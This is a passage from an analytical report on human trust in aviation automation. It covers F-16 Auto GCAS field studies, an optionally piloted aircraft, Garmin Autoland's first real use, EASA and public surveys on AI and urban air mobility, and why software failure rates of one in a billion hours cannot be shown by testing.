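After a crash, investigators can identify the moment when a different decision would have saved the flight. Turkish 1951 and Asiana 214 would probably not have crashed if their crews had abandoned their unstable approaches and gone around (climbed away for another attempt). But on the ordinary flights the working group observed, crews went around on only 3% of unstable approaches. Another 87% ended in a normal landing, and the remaining 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Because crews continued 97% of unstable approaches, continuing cannot by itself explain why these two flights crashed, and it is poor evidence that their pilots were unusually careless.

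Successful interventions seldom leave a public record. On two earlier flights, the aircraft in the Amsterdam accident had landed safely after its autothrottle wrongly cut thrust, but those events attracted wide attention only after the crash. The Asiana instructor who had encountered the HOLD exception several times had also landed safely. The working group found very few sources that record what pilots do well, and it rejected the common assumption that the number of minor incidents of a given type predicts the number of accidents.

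Suppose two airlines each operate a million flights, and on each flight the pilot either relies on the automation or takes over. For simplicity, assume that every automation error causes an accident unless the pilot takes over, and that taking over never causes one.

| | Automation is right | Automation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot relies on it** | Uneventful flight, seldom studied. Airline A: 989,000. Airline B: 999,970. | Accident, which investigators study. Airline A: 10. Airline B: 10. |
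| **Pilot takes over** | Unnecessary intervention, seldom recorded. Airline A: 1,000. Airline B: 10. | Successful intervention, recorded if the pilot reports it. Airline A: 9,990. Airline B: 10. |

Each airline had ten accidents, and in all of them the pilot relied on automation that was wrong. Airline A's pilots missed ten errors out of 10,000, or 0.1%, while airline B's missed ten out of 20, or 50%. Someone who saw only the accident reports couldn't tell the two airlines apart.

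Even the 50% figure does not prove that airline B's pilots trust the automation too much. The automation is wrong on only 20 flights in a million, so they have good reason to check it rarely. Whether they should take over more often depends on how much harm this would do, because interventions can cause accidents. The Air France crew lost control while flying by hand, and in the 2002 Überlingen collision one crew acted against a correct resolution advisory. If airline B's pilots flew every flight manually, they would avoid all ten accidents in the table, but the airline would have more accidents overall if hand-flying caused more than one per 100,000 flights.

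Observers on ordinary flights can supply some of the missing numbers, but only for fairly common errors. If they watched 9,155 flights at airline A, they could expect to see about 92 automation errors and how the pilots responded. Over the same number of flights at airline B, they could expect 0.18 errors, so they would most likely see none.

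## Trust measured on systems in service and in flight test

Since 2014, many US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can switch it off. Researchers questioned pilots about the system before and after it entered service, so it is one of the better-documented cases of trust in automation outside the laboratory.

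### Recovery at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity), then returns control to the pilot.

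*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance can switch it off. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past. Suppose a more cautious version would prevent all of them but interrupt pilots so often that they switched it off on 5% of flights. If the danger were the same on every flight, it would prevent only 95% of collisions, fewer than the less cautious version would if pilots left it on.

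The difficulty is deciding when to act. Ignoring the time needed to roll and to build up the pull, an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ loses roughly this much height in a pull-up of n g:

h ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second and pulling 5 g loses about 24 metres of height recovering from a 10° dive and about 800 metres recovering from a 60° dive. A system that always acted at 300 metres would interrupt the shallow dive more than six seconds early and act far too late in the steep one.

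The Auto GCAS team defined a nuisance by time, whereas earlier projects had used height above the ground. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and recovered by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the team identify recoveries that had started earlier or later than the pilot intended. From these flights the team worked out how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment at which a maximum-effort recovery would clear the ground. A system that acts within this interval can save the aircraft without interrupting a pilot who was about to recover anyway.

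Pilots can also anticipate an activation. Two chevrons on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, move together as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery.

### From resistance to acceptance

Pilots fiercely resisted the system even though it could save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California to find out what had changed their minds. The most important factor was that the system avoided false alarms. The pilots also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and the recovery manoeuvre, which resembled the one they had learned to fly themselves. They accepted the system much more readily once they were satisfied that it would not interfere with their work.

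These are the pilots' own explanations, and nobody tested them by giving some pilots a version of the system without chevrons or with an unfamiliar manoeuvre. Test pilots had also watched the system work repeatedly in planned dives, which squadron pilots would not normally do.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They found that pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well and trusted it appropriately. Reports that it had saved lives strengthened their trust, and they kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. When the system malfunctioned, pilots tended to blame the hardware.

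That last habit may explain why trust survived early faults. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites an earlier study in which a pilot had predicted that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. A pilot who attributes a malfunction to a failed component can go on trusting the method of recovery, much as operators of simulated process plants kept trusting the controllers that had not failed. Continued trust is sensible if the diagnosis is right, but it would be too high if the fault is in the software.

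Interviews can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test in a simulator, although they cannot establish on their own that trust was appropriate. Lyons and colleagues had worried that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly, and Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations. This would be an unusual kind of over-reliance, since the pilot would still be watching the display carefully but would accept more risk because the system was there.

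In *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Richardson (2017) analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots taken shortly after Auto GCAS entered service. The technology acceptance model predicts that people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and Richardson concluded that a version adapted to Auto GCAS was valid and useful. However, using Auto GCAS mostly means leaving it on, which takes no effort as long as it does not interfere, so a pilot might use it without believing that it would save her. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* is a later, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, so it does not provide a second sample.

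The same people also appear repeatedly in this research. Lyons, Ho and a member of the Edwards test organisation co-wrote both the test-pilot study and the field study. Richardson also co-wrote the field study, and Ho sat on his dissertation committee. These researchers had excellent access to pilots, which outsiders would struggle to get, but no separate team has checked their conclusions in these studies.

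### How much a save proves

*Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Hobbs and Li give the same totals, but this is not independent confirmation, because one of them works at the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force is Lockheed Martin's customer.

Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Sometimes there is little doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that on 5 May 2016 a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. The judgement is harder when the pilot is conscious, because the pilot might have pulled up a fraction of a second later, and investigators have to decide whether that would have been soon enough.

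The number of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system should have prevented and did not. Even if there had been none, 12 successes in 12 attempts would be a small sample. If p is the chance that the system succeeds each time, the lowest value consistent with that record at 95% confidence is given by

p¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78

The record would therefore be compatible with the 98% design target, but also with a system that failed one time in five.

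More saves do not necessarily mean more safety either. If pilots flew closer to the ground because they had the system, the number of saves would rise along with the risk. A better measure would be ground collisions per flight hour, compared between similar aircraft with and without the system.

Researchers could make that comparison within the F-16 fleet. Older aircraft with analogue flight-control computers could not run Auto GCAS, although Edwards AFB describes a programme to add digital cards that would allow it. They could compare collision rates and the lowest heights of recovery in aircraft with and without the system, before and after the upgrade. This would be stronger evidence than a list of saves. But the groups would not be random, because squadrons differ in their missions, training and terrain, and outsiders would need flight data that air forces have good reasons not to publish.

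There were 12 saves across the F-16 fleet in about nine years, so nearly all pilots rely on reports from colleagues and the Air Force for evidence that the system saves lives. Laboratory participants, by contrast, usually first use an aid on the day of the experiment and never hear how it performed for anyone else.

### An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot and intervenes when the pilot makes a dangerous mistake, whereas in most automated aircraft a human supervises the automation. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined how a small test team supervised a two-seat Challenger 2 light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Ribbit, a Toronto company, had fitted the automation. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot at a ground station could disconnect it and take over.

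The company collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the maximum demonstrated for the aircraft. It had not planned the flights as a study of trust. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, instrument displays and graphs, and estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how much they had trusted the automation at each moment. They considered evidence such as when the pilot disconnected the autopilot, whether a hand hovered over the switch, and how far the aircraft strayed from its intended path.

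Wang and colleagues interpreted these estimates with a model called IMPACTS homeostasis, or IMPACTS-H. The letters of IMPACTS stand for intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security, which are the qualities the model treats as supporting trust. The "homeostasis" part compares trust, T(t), with a threshold, θ(t), the amount of trust the person needs to let the automation continue. Both change with time, and the person intervenes when

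T(t) < θ(t)

A pilot may therefore take over even though her trust has not changed, because the situation has become more demanding.

The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft was slow and the task simple. Pilots still sometimes took over because they grew impatient with the automation, which accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. The engineers thought the system was behaving as designed. A company that counted every takeover as a sign of distrust would have misinterpreted these cases.

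During take-off, the threshold rose with speed, vibration and workload, and the pilot kept a hand over the disconnect switch. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced trust even when it was safe. The threshold fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the automation held its path more precisely and flew more smoothly than the test pilot. The threshold rose fastest and reached its highest values during landing, then returned to taxiing levels once the aircraft had left the runway.

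The pilots' behaviour did not always reflect how well the automation performed. In some tests, the pilot or the automation moved the controls back and forth at increasing frequency to measure how the aircraft responded. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew that the automation had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feeling of being in control and the physical stress of the motion both mattered.

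The study is a working paper on five people, and five of its seven authors work for Ribbit. Another, Hou, helped develop the model. People who knew how each flight had ended made the estimates from memory and video, sometimes years later. The tests lasted three years, but the published curves trace trust only within sample phases of flight, so they do not show whether the team trusted the aircraft more in 2023 than in 2021.

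The model is also hard to test, because a pilot's behaviour shows only whether trust is above or below the threshold. Adding 0.2 to both would leave every takeover at the same moment, so researchers can separate the two only by asking the pilot. If they may raise the threshold afterwards to explain any takeover, such as the impatient ones during taxiing, they can fit the model to every flight even if it predicted none of them. Wang and colleagues accept that such models cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions, and propose controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

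A pilot who keeps a hand over the switch may doubt the automation, or may simply be careful to guard the controls whenever there would be little time to react. In the Delft simulator experiment, pilots who kept their hands on the controls detected problems sooner.

### Emergency automatic landing

A passenger who activates Garmin's Autoland because the pilot has collapsed has to rely on it whether or not she trusts it. The system can also activate itself if it determines that the pilot is unable to fly. Its first reported use in an actual emergency, on 20 December 2025, fit neither situation well.

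A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, and Autoland activated and landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Its automated radio calls reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said afterwards that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and could still fly. It said they had chosen to leave the system on because of the mountains, cloud and icing, and because they did not know why the pressure had failed.

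According to that account, the pilots chose to rely on the automation when their own judgement might soon have deteriorated. Their decision seems reasonable, but the good outcome does not prove that it was the safer one, and the account comes from the pilots' own company. The landing shows that the system can complete its task outside a demonstration, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the system would fail.

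### AI pilots under test

Merlin, a Boston company, is developing Merlin Pilot, which Siff describes as a virtual safety pilot intended to fly autonomously later. These are aims for the product, not independent test results.

The two roles would also need different evidence. As a virtual safety pilot, the system would watch a human and help when something went wrong, somewhat like Auto GCAS. A pilot could learn from experience whether its help was timely and whether it interrupted her needlessly. If it later flew the aircraft while she supervised, she would need to know how often it made errors and whether she could catch them in time, and she could not learn either from years of its good advice. Acceptance of Auto GCAS also does not transfer easily to AI pilots, because, as Hobbs and Li point out, Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and has one simple response that every F-16 pilot understands.

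*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) is about the pilot's role in supervising a fighter's autopilot as it manoeuvres in combat. The pilot has to divide her attention between checking the autopilot and her other tasks, and the goal of the research is to find ways to direct that attention without adding to her workload.

Companies testing such systems could produce much better evidence about trust than totals of flights and hours. With a safety pilot aboard, engineers could introduce small, harmless deviations at safe heights on randomly chosen flights and record how long the supervising pilot took to notice. Another group of pilots could supervise a human making the same deviations. Comparing the two groups would show whether pilots in a real aircraft watch automation less closely than they watch a colleague. The F-16 and Ribbit studies had no such control group.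 Outsiders could check the result only if the company published data from the flights on which the pilot noticed nothing.

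## Surveys of professionals, passengers and people on the ground

The F-16 pilots and Ribbit's test team judged automation they had flown with. Most people affected by automated aircraft have no such experience, so researchers describe a situation and ask how they would feel.

### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey of aviation professionals on eight hypothetical uses of AI. EASA sent it to its own AI community and publicised it online for three weeks. Respondents had to work in aviation and either work with AI or be affected by it. Of the 231 responses EASA accepted, about 81% came from men, 77.5% from senior professionals and 17.3% from people working for national aviation authorities. The respondent profile separates industry from regulators, but not pilots from controllers or engineers. The survey closed in January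 2024, and EASA released the results in September 2025.

Respondents rated each scenario from 1 to 7 for comfort (feeling relaxed and free of negative thoughts), trust (believing that something is safe and reliable) and acceptance (being able to agree to it and approve of it). The scenario's score is the average of the three ratings. EASA also asked whether six of the scenarios needed regulation and who should oversee it. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports the answers.

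| What the AI system does | Score | Want regulation | Want EASA to oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures a lone pilot's workload with body sensors | 4.18 | 93.1% | 60.1% |
| Starts a go-around automatically | 4.46 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Helps decide whether an aircraft is airworthy | 4.36 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 | 80.5% | 58.6% |
| Assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 | 82.7% | 51.8% |
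| Recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 | 87.9% | 58.8% |
| Replaces a controller, who may lose skills | About 3.6 | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| Works in a team with a controller | 4.71 | 98.3% | 68.0% |

Berlenga reports a comfort rating of 3.62 for replacing a controller, and the other averages imply a similar overall score. Respondents expected controllers to lose skills they no longer practised and to be unable to recover the situation manually if the technology failed. The 747 pilots Casner studied had some similar trouble when they flew without automation.

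### What an average of 4.4 means

The average rating over all eight scenarios was 4.4. Comfort was highest at 4.58, then acceptance at 4.34 and trust at 4.28. The midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7 is 4, the rating labelled neutral, although Berlenga treats 3.5 as the midpoint. The professionals were therefore only slightly positive on average, and their trust rating for the body sensors, 3.86, was slightly negative.

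The detailed answers about the body sensors suggest that most people had an opinion and disagreed with one another, although Berlenga interprets the middling averages as a lack of clear opinion, without strong polarisation. Of the 192 people who rated their comfort, 25 chose the lowest rating, 35 chose the highest and only 24 chose the neutral one. The standard deviation is about 2.0, the same as if the answers had been spread evenly over all seven ratings. An airline information campaign aimed at undecided staff would address only about one in eight of these people.

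The trust question also differed between scenarios. For the body sensors, EASA asked people how much they trusted that their data would stay private and confidential. Someone who was sure that the sensors measured workload perfectly could still answer 1 if they distrusted the airline or anyone else with access to the data. In the teaming scenario, the trust rating concerned whether the system could ensure safety as well as a human controller, which is much closer to trust in a machine's competence. An average of the two kinds of answer is therefore hard to interpret.

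Acceptance did not require trust. Ninety-five people accepted the body sensors, but only 64 expressed any trust that the data would stay private, so at least 31 accepted the system without expressing that trust, though some may have skipped the question. Perhaps they thought the safety benefit was worth the loss of privacy, or felt that, as employees, they could not refuse. In its press release, EASA (2025) nevertheless presented the score of 4.4 as the professionals' acceptance of AI and described it as cautious optimism.

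### Reasons for rejection and the wish for regulation

Berlenga writes that two thirds of the professionals rejected at least one scenario, but her count, 171 out of 231, is 74%. This share depends heavily on how many scenarios people see. If each person had an independent 16% chance of rejecting each of the eight scenarios, about three quarters would reject at least one. The results for single scenarios are more informative. Of those who answered about the body sensors, 35% rejected the system, 52% accepted it and 13% had no opinion.

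EASA asked people who rejected a scenario what would change their minds and whether they had other ethical concerns. Berlenga sorted the answers into 2,395 items. About 30% concerned the AI system, including its performance, and 28% concerned harm to the people using it, such as intrusion, threats to their jobs and psychological strain. Data accounted for 11% and threats to aviation safety for 6%. The 6% figure probably understates concern about safety, because complaints about poor performance would belong in the first category.

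The number of items is also not the number of people. The 64 people who rejected the body sensors gave 580 items, or about nine each, so a few talkative respondents could shift the percentages. EASA did not ask these questions of people who had accepted a scenario, who may also have had concerns.

Respondents had much firmer opinions about regulation than about the systems themselves. Four in five wanted rules even for allocating terminals, which has little to do with safety. Teaming with a controller had the second-highest score of all the scenarios, yet almost everyone wanted it regulated. Some people may be willing to trust a system because they expect a regulator to check it, so wanting regulation does not necessarily mean distrusting the system. Support for EASA as the overseer is weaker evidence, because EASA asked the question and recruited partly from people who already followed its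 work.

In its questions on human-machine teaming, EASA also asked who should be responsible and accountable for outcomes. Respondents placed the most responsibility on the organisation that deploys the system (34%) and the least on the human who uses it (13%). For accountability, the shares were 39% and 6%. These answers are hard to reconcile with designs that depend on the operator to catch every error.

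### Passengers and the public

EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* mentions plans for a second survey, of the general public. According to the Romanian news site Money.ro, EASA was preparing it for 2026 with five scenarios: automatic safe landing of drones, planning air traffic before flights depart, predicting maintenance faults, taxiing without human control, and planning airport operations such as gates and delays. EASA wants to know when people would let AI make decisions as well as recommend them, and whether they think a human must always be able to intervene. EASA does not appear to have published results by early October 2026.

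The professionals' scenarios also included maintenance and airport planning, so the answers on those topics should be comparable if EASA keeps the wording similar. But none of the five new scenarios is about whether passengers would board an airliner with one pilot or none, so the survey will reveal little about public support for proposals to reduce crews.

*Passenger perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in airline operations* surveyed 320 airline passengers in Spain about AI in air traffic management, predictive maintenance, passenger service and sustainability. A passenger may welcome AI in all of these areas and still want two pilots in the cockpit, so surveys about AI in airlines can easily miss opposition to removing a pilot. Passengers also never see most of this work. They can judge a rebooking tool from experience, but their opinion of predictive maintenance has to depend on what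 they think of airlines, engineers or AI in general.

Even a direct question about pilots needs careful wording, because "one pilot" could mean that a second pilot is resting in the cabin or that there is no second pilot on board. Similarly, respondents could take "no pilot" to mean that a remote pilot is supervising from the ground or that the aircraft makes every decision itself. They may also answer differently if told that the fare is 30% lower or that a regulator has approved the flight. Polls taken ten years apart can show a change in opinion only if they used the same wording and chose respondents in the same way.

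In EASA's survey of professionals, 52% said they would accept body sensors in a scenario where their airline had already decided to fly with one pilot, assisted by an AI system on the ground. They were not approving single-pilot flights, though the result could be misused to suggest that they were. A pilot who opposed the whole arrangement might still want the ground system to detect when she was overloaded.

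### People under the flight path

In 2021, EASA studied what city residents thought of urban air mobility, meaning drones and air taxis that carry goods and people in and around cities. The study combined an online survey of 4,000 people in six European metropolitan areas, including Barcelona, Budapest, Hamburg, Milan and Paris, with 40 longer interviews and a simulation of aircraft noise (AIN, 2021). According to Aerospace Testing International, EASA chose respondents to represent a cross-section of each city's population. This makes the sample much better than one made up of volunteers, but it leaves out the countryside and small towns that a cargo aircraft might serve.

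Initially, 83% of respondents felt positive about the idea, and 71% were willing to try the services. Neither figure measures what people on the ground would tolerate, since someone happy to try an air taxi once may still object to forty a day flying over her garden.

In EASA's *Urban air mobility*, the most popular uses were carrying injured people to hospital and delivering medical supplies to hospitals, at 41% each. Faster emergency response was the most widely expected benefit (71%), ahead of fewer traffic jams (51%). Respondents had different concerns about delivery drones and air taxis.

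| Concern | Drones | Air taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 44% | 37% |
| Security | 39% | 29% |
| Environment | 35% | 38% |
| Noise | 28% | 38% |

Privacy was not among the top three concerns, although some respondents may have counted it as part of security. More people worried about the safety of drones than about the safety of air taxis, which is odd because an air taxi is heavier and carries people. Respondents may have pictured themselves riding in the air taxi but standing under the drone, or assumed that regulators would check a passenger aircraft more thoroughly. The percentages alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

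EASA carried out the study in early 2021, when it expected services in European cities around 2024 or 2025. It warned that attitudes might change once people experienced real flights. Residents may get used to the sound or find that it bothers them more each month. The noise simulation is a little more realistic than a questionnaire because people hear a recording before they answer, but a short recording cannot reproduce a year of living under a route.

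### Why people demand more of risks imposed on them

Respondents in the 2021 study wanted the new aircraft to be as safe as aviation is now. For people on the ground, that demand can be stricter than it looks, because they may be exposed to far more flights than a passenger is. This difference in exposure explains some of what looks like a double standard. If a passenger takes two flights a year and a drone route passes over a house 50 times a day, the residents experience 18,250 overflights a year. To give them the same annual risk as the passenger, each overflight would have to be about 9,000 times less dangerous to them than each flight is to her.

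People also differ in what they gain. Let B be the benefit of a flight to one person, n the nuisance it causes her, p the chance that it kills her and L the weight she gives to her own death. She has reason to welcome the flight if

B − n − p·L > 0

For a traveller who saves an hour, B may be large enough to justify a small risk. If a bystander gains nothing, B is zero and the result stays negative however small p becomes, so safer engineering weakens her objection without giving her a reason to agree. The popularity of medical flights fits this reasoning, since anyone might need an ambulance one day, though respondents may instead have been thinking of the patient.

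Whether people choose a risk matters separately from whether they benefit from it. A passenger who doubts the automation can take the train, but a resident can avoid the aircraft only by moving house. The resident can reasonably object that nobody asked her, even if the danger is tiny and the operator offers compensation. She can also do little to check whether the risk is as small as the operator claims.

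An economist might reply that a death is equally bad whoever chose the risk, and that spending the money for protecting bystanders on passengers instead might save more lives. The two groups also overlap. Residents order parcels, and a patient who can reach hospital only by air taxi has little choice about the risks. These points count against an unlimited demand for safety on the ground. They don't resolve the complaint of a resident who gets the noise while other people get the parcels, because that complaint is more about fairness than the number of deaths.

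### Drone pilots judging other people's flights

Knowing more about flying does not necessarily make people more permissive. In *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) studied what the public would want from software that automatically approves or refuses requests to fly drones. They asked people to decide whether imaginary flights should go ahead.

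The researchers described each flight by its pilot, drone, conditions and mission, with three levels for each. They used nine of the 81 possible combinations. Each participant saw five of the nine, chosen at random, and approved or rejected each one. The researchers recruited at an airport open day, through an organisation for emergency responders who use drones, and on online forums and social media. They received 96 responses and kept 46.

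Certified drone pilots approved fewer requests than the other participants. Gohar and colleagues suggest that training had taught the pilots to look for hazards. They also suggest that the short descriptions may have made the pilots cautious, in which case they might approve more flights after reading a full application. Either explanation would make their caution a professional habit rather than distrust of automation, because participants were judging flights and not the software.

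One request came from a novice who wanted to inspect a building in good conditions but had previously lost control of a different drone and hit a house. Of the certified pilots, five approved, ten refused and one was unsure. Among the others, six approved, three refused and one was unsure. Leaving out the undecided, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the groups held the same view. The overall difference between the groups is more interesting than this single case, but it still comes from a small sample of volunteers, most of whom already flew drones. Only nine described themselves as concerned community members.

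In their comments, some participants rejected AI for this job. Others would accept it if a person monitored the decisions and could step in. Gohar and colleagues cite a projection of up to 65,000 drone operations an hour by 2035. If every flight needed a request and a human spent five minutes on each, about 5,400 reviewers would have to work at the same time. Reviewing only the hardest 1% would take about 54 reviewers, but they would depend on the software to identify the hard cases and could make omission errors when it failed to flag one.

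Participants also raised the question of who benefits. Some feared that commercial drones, or rules requiring expensive equipment, would force hobbyists out of the air. Others thought the authorities were already too strict, given how little harm small drones had done. Bystanders who gain nothing from either commercial or hobby flying might consider both complaints irrelevant.

### How far stated attitudes can be trusted

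People who volunteer for a survey can differ from those who ignore it. Suppose that 5,000 aviation professionals accept an AI system and 5,000 reject it. If 3% of the first group and 1.5% of the second answer a survey, there will be 150 favourable answers and 75 unfavourable ones, or 67% acceptance. The usual margin of error for 225 answers, about six percentage points, does not include this bias because it assumes a random sample. The bias could equally run the other way if worried people were more likely to answer. EASA's survey of professionals is therefore better evidence of which concerns exist than of how common they are.

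Surveys about imagined situations have another weakness, because respondents cannot feel the turbulence or the long delay and lose nothing by giving an answer they would not act on. Questionnaires about complacency had a similar weakness in the laboratory. Airlines and drone companies could learn more from what people do when they have a real choice, such as how many passengers pay extra for a conventional flight at the same hour. Bystanders don't buy tickets, so researchers would have to compare complaints before and after a service begins with those in a similar district without one. Even then, a lack of complaints could mean that residents had given up complaining.

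It would also help if surveys asked separately about the machine and the people who vouch for it. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that in a European Commission poll on digital life in early 2026, 80% agreed that AI development should be carefully regulated even if this constrained developers. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 51% in the same poll thought their digital rights were well protected, up from 44% in the previous survey. The poll was not about aviation, and the two questions cover different things, but it suggests that more people want protection than believe they have it.

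An aviation survey could measure how much a regulator's approval adds to public trust. Researchers would describe the same automated aircraft to everyone, but tell a random half of respondents that only the manufacturer had declared it safe, and the other half that EASA had also approved it. They would then compare the two groups' willingness to fly. If EASA's approval made a large difference, public trust in the aircraft would depend largely on trust in EASA, and a scandal at the agency could quickly reduce it even if the aircraft had not changed.

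## The evidence designers rely on

The reliability of a regulator's approval depends on evidence that comes mostly from the company that designed the aircraft. Its engineers work out what could happen if each function failed, decide how improbable each failure has to be, and collect evidence that the design meets those requirements. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to do this for airliners. This guidance accompanies the FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the criteria for aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines.

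### From hazard to target

Engineers consider both the loss of a function and its malfunction, because a wrong output can be more dangerous than none. If a traffic display goes blank, the pilot knows that she has lost it. If it wrongly shows an empty sky, she may stop looking. The engineers judge how each failure would affect the aircraft, the crew and other people, and put it in one of five classes. Failures with no effect on safety have no target, and the rest have these limits:

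| Class | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

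The last column gives the usual development assurance level in DO-178, an industry software standard that the FAA recognises. Level A requires the most checking.

A separate rule prohibits designs in which a single failure, however improbable, could be catastrophic. An engineer therefore can't justify relying on one part by calculating that it will almost never break.

### One failure in a billion hours

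The billion-hour figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts, the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. To avoid having to add up every hazard, it assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

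10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

An aircraft with 500 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would fail catastrophically five times as often as the British intended. The FAA's better reason for keeping the figure is that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. But the single-failure rule and engineers' judgement also contributed to that record, so it does not validate the number alone.

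If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours each a year over 25 years, the fleet accumulates 75 million flight hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of occurring in that time, so the target roughly means that the failure should never happen on any aircraft of that type.

Now suppose that engineers want to demonstrate this by testing, and that the function fails at a constant rate λ. The probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, they need enough hours to bring this probability down to 0.05:

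T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to accumulate three billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 342 years. Strictly, any change to the software would restart the count.

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly measure how reliable such software is. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered a program about which engineers know only that it has run for t hours without failing. If the engineers thought every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance that the program will survive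 another t hours is one half.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by projecting the improvement they see as they remove bugs. They used data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.08% during testing. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

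Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version is wrong once in a million executions and the errors are independent, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult. Multiplying the versions' error rates wrongly assumes that their errors are independent, as does multiplying the miss rates of two pilots.

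Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, partly disagrees with this pessimism. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be only 16 days. This exception does not apply to a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

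Testing is more useful for less demanding targets. To support a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 rigs could complete in about four months. The result would still apply only to the conditions simulated on the rigs.

### Evidence from design and process

For the strictest targets, engineers can use redundancy and calculate how failures combine. Suppose that an aircraft can land with either of two computers, and that each fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

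10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which meets the target. But if 1% of failures affect both computers, perhaps through a shared power supply, the chance is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred times over the limit. Engineers therefore search for common causes such as fires, leaking fluids and sensors that feed more than one system.

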